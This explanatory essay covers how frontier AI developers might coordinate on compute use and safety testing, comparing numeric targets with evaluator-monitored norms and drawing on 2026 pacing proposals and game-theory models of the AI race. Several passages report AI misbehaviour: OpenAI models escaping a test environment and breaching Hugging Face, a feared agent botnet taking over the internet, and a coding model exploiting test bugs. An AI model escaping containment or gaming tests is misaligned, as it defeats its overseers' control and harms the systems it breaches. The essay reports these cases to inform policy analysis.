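# Coordination among frontier AI developers on compute use and safety testing, with and without numeric targets

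## What the developers would be agreeing on

Coordination among frontier AI developers means that competing companies accept common rules on how they use computing power and test their models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI fit that description, though any new release can change the list. A common rule binds every developer in the group, whereas rivals may take advantage of a company that restrains itself alone.

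Several heads of frontier AI companies now say publicly that they would slow down, or test more, if the others did the same. Most of the terms they have suggested concern either compute or safety tests.

### Compute and what developers use it for

The word "compute" covers both the equipment (chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them) and the amount of calculation it performs. Engineers count the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers. To estimate the total for a training run, they multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip can perform per second and by the length of the run in seconds, then correct for the time chips spend waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip can perform 10^15 operations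 per second, and the chips average 40% of that speed. The run takes 20,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.4, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some of a developer's compute goes to capability research, the work of making models more capable, which includes training new models and running the many smaller experiments that precede a large training run. Some goes to safety research, which is work on making models behave as their developers intend, noticing when they do not, and preventing misuse. Much of the rest serves customers, since answering each question typed into a chatbot briefly occupies chips. The developer's research share is the fraction of its compute that goes to capability research.

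The same chips can often do any of this work, so a developer can change how it divides compute from one week to the next without buying anything. The categories also overlap. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research under most definitions, and it also improves the company's product.

### Safety tests and when they happen

In a safety test, people or other AI systems give a model tasks and record what it does. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Other tests check for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what the developer intended. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that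 the US government require tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development.

The major developers already test their models before release. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei now wants them to assess risks earlier as well, before they train a model and before their own staff use it. Before training, there is no new model to examine, so a developer can only study the previous one, forecast the next one's capabilities, and check that the company's security would be adequate for it. The advantage of assessing risks this early is that the company has not yet paid for pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

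The case for testing models before internal use rests on a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it.

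### One agreement, written twice

Three hypothetical frontier developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want to slow their race to give safety work time to catch up. Their lawyers prepare two drafts of an agreement.

The first draft contains a numeric target, a rule that fixes a quantity in advance: *in every quarter, at least 20% of each company's compute goes to safety research.* A company breaches it when its share falls below 20%, whatever the reason and whether or not anyone comes to harm. Suppose Alder uses 1,000 units of compute in a quarter, with 550 for customers, 270 for capability research and 180 for safety research. Its share is 18%, so it is in breach. If the lawyers had written "20% of research compute" instead, Alder's share would have been 180 out of 450, or 40%, and it would have complied. Any dispute will be about what goes into the total and which projects count as safety research.

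The other draft contains a monitored norm, a rule stated as a principle whose observance an outside party judges case by case: *no model helps to build its successor until an outside evaluator finds that its developer understands it well enough.* A company breaches this rule by using the model to work on the successor before the evaluator has reached a finding, or despite an unfavourable one. The rule specifies no quantity of compute, so the parties must instead trust the evaluator's judgement of "well enough", on which two competent evaluators could differ, and agree on what "helps to build" covers. Anthropic reported in June, as Nolan notes, that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, so on a strict reading the norm would take an everyday tool away from a developer's engineers each time a new model arrived.

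The same conduct can pass under one draft and fail under the other:

| What the company does in the quarter | Under the 20% target | Under the monitored norm |
|---|---|---|
| Alder gives 18% of its compute to safety research, and waits for the evaluator's approval before its new model works on the next one | Breach | No breach |
| Birch gives 25%, and sets its new model to work on the next one while the evaluator is still testing | No breach | Breach |
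| Cedar gives exactly 20%, mostly to projects of little value, and obtains the evaluator's approval | No breach | No breach |

Other numeric targets include a ceiling on the FLOP used in a training run and a waiting period in days. An agreement could also combine numeric and non-numeric requirements, for instance by requiring both a minimum wait and an evaluator's approval.

### How the question became practical in 2026

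Until the summer of 2026, demands for a common limit on pace came mainly from outside the industry. On 28 July, employees of the companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy carries 1,171 names, and Nolan, writing the next day, counted more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support work among several countries on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems carry out AI research.

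They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause. Some were less patient, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines. In a personal comment added to *Pacing the Frontier*, he urged the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

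Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form the systems would build their successors without human involvement. His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

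By pacing he means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. He concedes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can, in his view, and even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

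1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's, a continuing view of its work. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult, Amodei writes, and needs government support.
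3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only step 2 would create a common limit on pace among rival companies, and in the outline Amodei attaches no figure to it.

The four biggest developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, were more doubtful about what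 would follow, citing competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. On 29 September developers did sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary.

Figures entered the discussion on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the speed limit would forbid developers to use their latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days, and the government could halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi supports much of the plan but complains,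 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that it leaves open the central question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

Anthropic also announced that it had unilaterally put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The article still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic's prospectus told investors of a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.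 But rivals asked to match the delay would have little evidence of it beyond Anthropic's own statements.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) may become relative to people. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The company suggested a way to measure capability for this purpose. It also called for common standards, so that a company that takes more time to test does not lose ground to faster rivals, and said that its September pause in training its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

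By the end of November, Anthropic was asking Congress for a law that combined fixed waiting periods with outside judgement, while OpenAI was asking for shared capability thresholds whose values nobody had set. Business Standard found no agreed measure of how far a model may exceed human abilities before restrictions apply, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Alder, Birch and Cedar would leave that last decision to their evaluator.

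The proposals also have opponents who want fewer rules altogether. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers can absorb its fixed costs and small ones cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

No binding common limit on the pace of development had emerged by early December. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York require testing, disclosure or incident reporting from large developers, but they do not limit how quickly models may improve, according to Business Standard. On 3 December officials and the signatories of the White House accord set their first deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with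 signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the deadlines concerns pace, and the accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. Congress is the most likely source of a binding rule, and large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have improved the chances of safety legislation there, according to The Business Times.

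## Why each developer speeds up when all would gain from going slower

A developer that slows down alone falls behind, while its rivals keep building models that could harm everyone. If all slowed down together, none would fall behind and the danger could be smaller. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each party chooses sensibly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

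### Two developers, four outcomes

Suppose Alder and Birch, two of the hypothetical companies introduced earlier, each decide whether to pace or to race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Alder, and the second is its value to Birch. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

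If Birch paces, Alder gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Alder therefore races whatever it expects Birch to do, Birch reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. Promises do not help, because each company does better by breaking its promise. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make pacing the better choice, so Amodei's appeal to Congress fits this table. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

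Now suppose that racing against a pacing rival is worth 2 instead of 4, because a single racing developer could still cause a catastrophe that ruins both. Alder then prefers to pace if Birch paces (3 against 2) and to race if Birch races (1 against 0). If *p* is the probability that Birch paces, pacing is worth 3*p* to Alder and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so Alder should pace when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because each company needs only enough evidence to believe that the other will pace.

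Executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did are describing a stag hunt, in which each company does best when all slow down. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which does better by racing whatever its rivals do, could say the same to persuade them to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing is not in a competitor's own interest because it adds to the risks, its supporters may overestimate the prize, and racing by one side makes its opponents more likely to race.

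### Early models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing.

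When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that ratio exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams choose complete safety. Surprisingly, by the same formulas, letting two teams with *e* = 1 know how capable each of them is raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

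This race has a finish line, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who then worked at OpenAI, note that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely, each of which changes a number in the calculation for Alder and Birch. Greater trust raises *p*. The other four are a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a worse outcome when neither cooperates.

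They also ask why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, do not cut safety in the same way. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI developers face weaker pressure because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company could cover the losses from a large enough disaster.

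Askell and colleagues concede that being first may matter less than they assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. Cooperation is also easier when developers deal with each other repeatedly than when they choose only once. But Askell and colleagues have in mind a narrower kind of cooperation than pacing, in which developers maintain an acceptable level of safety work while still competing over research. A common rule on pace limits the research, which is where each company hopes to get ahead.

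### A race measured in compute

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how much faster developers go when they race. He expresses their choice of speed as a research share, so his model bears directly on numeric targets for compute. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and checked the output himself.

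The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a research share and keep it throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of compute, and customers get the rest. Installed compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and quadrupling the compute in research only doubles the pace of progress. At a research share of 50%, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% lengthens it only to about 22 months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

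Danger accrues every month that a capable model is in use. Each step up in capability adds more, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and a year of it at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer has therefore learned more from safety research when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer exposed to the monthly danger at that level. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stand to earn.

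Half of the industry's total value is a commercial prize awarded at the end, and the developers share the other half equally. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize without guaranteeing it. The contest sensitivity, κ, sets the size of this advantage. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a developer with a one-year lead over a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third when all three are level.

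### The hurdle for a month of delay

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts the delay. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. The "value of a month", *V*, is how much one more month lowers *H*. A value of 8.3% means that *H* falls by 0.083, which would lower a 75% probability to about 73%.

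In his main case, a month of delay removes a lot of danger when research is fast but only a little when it is already slow. Developers therefore keep slowing down until another month of delay is worth only their hurdle, the smallest value they will accept.

Under a common rule all three arrive together, so delay leaves each one's odds of the prize at one third. Its only cost is that the money comes later. With a discount rate *r* of 0.25% a month, the hurdle is:

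*V* = *r* = 0.25% a month

Alder faces a different calculation when it decides alone. A month's delay costs it the same 0.25% in discounting, plus about 2.5% of its expected payoff because its odds of winning the prize fall. In return, only the danger from Alder's own models declines, which is a third of the reduction that the three would achieve together. A third of *V* must therefore cover 2.75%, so *V* must reach 8.25%. For *N* developers, with π as the prize's share of the industry's value, the racing hurdle is:

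*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.50, it has three parts:

| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, as under a common rule | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | about 8.3 |

The hazard externality arises because Alder's delay also protects Birch and Cedar, but Alder gains nothing from protecting them. In total, a racing developer will delay by a month only if the delay adds 33 times as much safety as the three would require if they decided together.

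### What the race and the common rule produce

Gan calculates the following outcomes:

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
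| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

One developer's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If Alder alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, Birch and Cedar slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. If Alder alone cuts its share to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at 10%. Alder also can't count on its rivals to slow at all, because with a smaller prize, a modest cut by Alder would make them speed up. By these estimates, a unilateral step like Anthropic's 14-day wait does some good, but most of the benefit comes only if the other developers take it too.

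Each developer races harder when there are more of them. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. That result assumes the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same regardless of the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, research shares can fall as developers join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five developers.

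If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would have to weigh the full danger it adds, and the average research share would fall to 0.06%, as under the common rule. In practice, publication would achieve less than this, because delays give the publisher a head start, companies keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Full publication would make following much easier. The same article argues that limits on American developers' compute or methods would shrink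 the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

Developers offset part of the benefit of more safety research by speeding up. In Gan's model, when every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety, each raises its research share from 50% to 75%, and the catastrophe probability falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on pace, the probability is 4.1%. Developers also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain.

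Gan applies this finding to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, and concludes that the accord will not slow the race because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits may reduce the risk by raising safety effort, within the limits just given. Making the accord law would bind the companies to the audits but still leave each free to choose its speed. Gan does not model how well auditors do their work. He also does not calculate what developers would do under a monitored norm that let an evaluator delay work on the next model, so his conclusion about the accord does not apply to that kind of rule.

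### How much of the gap the contest explains

If the prize did not depend on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% in the race to 12%. A common rule would lower it to 6%. Removing the contest would therefore achieve 91% of the reduction that a common rule would (63 of 69 percentage points).

The contest's share of the gap changes if the hazard externality is removed first. Suppose each developer still competes for the prize but takes full account of the danger its own research adds. Its hurdle is then *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.75% a month. Research falls to 3.1% of compute and the catastrophe probability to 33%. The contest then explains only the remaining drop from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the gap.

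Both calculations are correct because the two forces multiply each other. The prize gives a developer a private gain of 2.5% for every month it saves. The developer takes account of only a third of the danger it adds, so that gain counts three times as much in the hurdle, or 7.5%. Removing either force also removes the multiplication, so each calculation attributes that extra effect to whichever force it removes first. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65%.

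Policies that reduce competition between developers and policies that hold them responsible for the danger they create can therefore each do much to slow the race, even without the other. For example, a liability law that made companies pay for the harm they cause might slow it considerably even if the reward for winning stayed the same.

### Where the figures come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them judgments. The 50% research share is an assumption. He chose κ so that racing developers would settle on that share, so the 7.5% for the contest is what remained of the hurdle after the other two parts were counted. The result is sensitive to this choice. With half the contest sensitivity, developers put 8% of compute into research, and the catastrophe probability is 49%.

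A common rule reduces risk by less if full speed is less dangerous. If full speed carries a 25% risk, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. The contest then explains 69% of the gap when it is removed first, and 44% on average. Below a risk of about 12%, no contest sensitivity reproduces the 50% share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past that share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. A full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the scenarios those figures cover, but they are low enough to make the 75% case look like the upper end of a range, which is how Gan treats it.

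The common rule's 0.06% is hard to take literally. It is about one eight-hundredth of the racing share, which amounts to a near halt. The period still ends after 69 months only because compute keeps doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over that time. Companies that had almost stopped improving their models would have to keep buying chips fast enough to sustain that growth.

The optimum is so low partly because the developers in the model earn nothing until the end. The model leaves out revenue from customers and any benefit to the public from better models along the way. This also explains some of the racing results. When developers spend 25% of compute on safety and 75% on research, nothing is left for customers, and real companies could not afford that for long. Investors would notice, since Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations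 about AI. However, the model also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies, and counting it would favour going even slower. The version with a 12-month limit on delay, where the risk falls from 75% to 47%, is a more useful guide to what a politically possible rule might achieve.

The benefit of going slower also depends on safety research progressing during the delay. If researchers learned nothing in that time, slower development would only add months of exposure to risk, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. Gan's main case assumes that researchers learn at the same rate throughout the takeoff period. If they learn more from stronger models, as Amodei thinks, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length.

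The direction of the result depends on fewer assumptions. As long as a month of delay adds more safety when research is faster, any contest that rewards speed leads developers deciding separately to go faster than they would if they decided jointly.

### Whether danger can slow the race by itself

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and observe what the other does. Safety knowledge in this model advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of it. Once either firm's capability does, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

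When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone) and racing is not. A firm that pauses can expect its rival to hold back too, because the rival also wants to survive. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and which occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In that range, as in a stag hunt, an agreement without penalties could work by changing those expectations. But the firms must be able to see each other's progress, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when they can hide it. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information, largely because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to a rival's move.

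*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen when each expects the other to go ahead anyway, because each then faces the catastrophe whether or not it races, so the size of the catastrophe no longer affects its choice. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, and the disagreement is about whether a developer's restraint changes what its rivals do. But they assume a visible line between safe and unsafe capability, which nobody has yet drawn for real models.

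If danger does not slow the race by itself, someone has to set a common rule and enforce it. Gan assumes this is possible and leaves out the cost. Developers would be strongly tempted to cheat. By his formulas, if all three developers had agreed on a research share of 0.06% and Alder secretly used 0.33%, Alder would finish about 14 months before the others and nearly triple its odds against each of them. To catch the cheating, an inspector would have to notice that about a quarter of one percent of Alder's compute had moved from one use to another.

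## Why compute and capability are hard to compare across companies

An inspector could notice a shift that small only if Alder, Birch and Cedar counted compute in the same way. A common rule could be based on training compute, the research share, or model capability. Developers keep their own compute records and publish little of them, and researchers have no settled way to measure capability.

### Two estimates of training compute

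Engineers can estimate training compute from the hardware. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their top speed (their utilisation) and performed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

They can also estimate it from the model. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the short pieces of text on which it trains. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute *C* is therefore:

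*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 23 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.3 × 10^13), or 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips in the earlier example could have trained it.

The two estimates rarely agree this closely. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and guessing 30% instead of 40% lowers the hardware estimate to 5.2 × 10^25. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* should then count only the parameters used. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters per token, the second estimate would be a tenth as large. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers. A typical AI chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can roughly double its FLOP count with the same chips in the same time.

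The developer has all these inputs in its own logs. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many the developer used and for how long, but may not know what the developer used them for. Most leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so rivals have to guess.

### What the total should include

Both formulas describe a single pretraining run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief on measuring training compute in May 2024. A few months later OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, and compute used after pretraining began to matter much more.

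Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose Alder's 500-billion-parameter model makes 100 attempts at each of 10 million problems, and an attempt averages 10,000 tokens. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so the attempts take 10^25 FLOP. Alder then trains the model on the best quarter of them, which takes 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the training steps would leave out more than half of the total compute.

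Alder may also have an older model write synthetic data, meaning artificial text for the new model to train on. And it may have abandoned an earlier run that went badly. Its full spending could look like this:

| Alder's spending on one model | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data written by an older model | 1.0 × 10^25 |
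| Attempts at problems in reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best attempts | 0.75 × 10^25 |
| Total | about 1.2 × 10^26 |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in some US state laws, falls between the first line and the total, so whether Alder exceeds it depends on what the rule includes.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", widens the gap. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher on the same tokens takes 10^25, more than three times as much. Neither figure includes the teacher's training, without which the student would be much weaker. If a rule counted only the student's training, a developer could release a series of capable small models that all appeared to use little compute.

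Training totals don't include the compute used to run a model. Alder's model needs about 10^12 operations per token it generates, so an answer after 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^15 FLOP and an answer after a million tokens takes 10^18. On hard problems, the longer attempt is often much better. A developer that has reached a training limit can therefore still improve its results by letting the model run for longer or by running many copies at once.

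### Why the research share depends on labels

A target for the share of compute used for research doesn't require working out what went into any one model, but it does require judging the purpose of each job. Scheduling software records which team ran a job, on how many chips and for how long. The developer has to supply the purpose, and many jobs have more than one.

Suppose Alder finds that its coding model passes tests by exploiting bugs in them, and uses 30 units of compute to train it to stop. This is alignment work, but it also gives customers code that works. In the earlier example, Alder gave 180 of its 1,000 units to safety research and missed the 20% target by 20 units. If it had recorded these 30 units as capability research, it could meet the target by relabelling them as safety research, without changing how it used its compute.

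Evaluations also serve both safety and capability work. A safety team can use a test of whether a model can automate research as a warning, and the capability team can use the same test to measure its progress. Safety researchers need strong models to study, so a developer could count part of a pretraining run as safety compute. Internal use is also hard to classify. When Alder's engineers have the model write code for its successor, the chips do the same work as when they serve a customer. If 50 of the 550 units recorded as customer service went to Alder's own engineers, its research share was 32% rather than 27%.

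A safety team's share of compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose Birch gives its safety team 20 of every 100 chips, but those chips are old and run at a quarter of the speed of the rest. The team has 20% of the chips but about 6% of the computing power.

### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

Even a perfect count would lose its meaning with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP achieves after *t* years what once took *C* × *g*^*t*. A limit that is meant to hold capability steady would have to fall at the same rate:

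| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth after two years | Limit needed by then to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough to schedule yearly cuts to a compute limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×, so the 6× case is just above the range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain over those years appears only in large training runs, and that small models improved far more slowly. If that is right, no single rate suits every company, and a limit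 that fell each year would hurt a developer well below the frontier more than the leaders.

Both estimates also cover only the period before AI systems did much of the research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's pretraining progress accelerated steeply in 2026. He attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but he thinks AI-driven research could produce many further advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. If regulators lowered a limit assuming 3× a year and the true rate was 6×, developers would have four times the intended effective compute after two years.

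A compute limit would still slow developers down, since they could no longer combine better methods with larger training runs. It might also slow progress on methods if it covered the experiments needed to find them. But companies keep their best methods secret, so two developers at the same limit may end up with models that have quite different capabilities.

### Benchmarks combined into an index

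A rule could limit capability directly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". To do that, they would need a common scale for measuring the capability of every company's models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, is the nearest thing to one. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and Epoch chooses the values that best fit all known scores under this formula:

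expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same one. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports Epoch's estimate that the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year.

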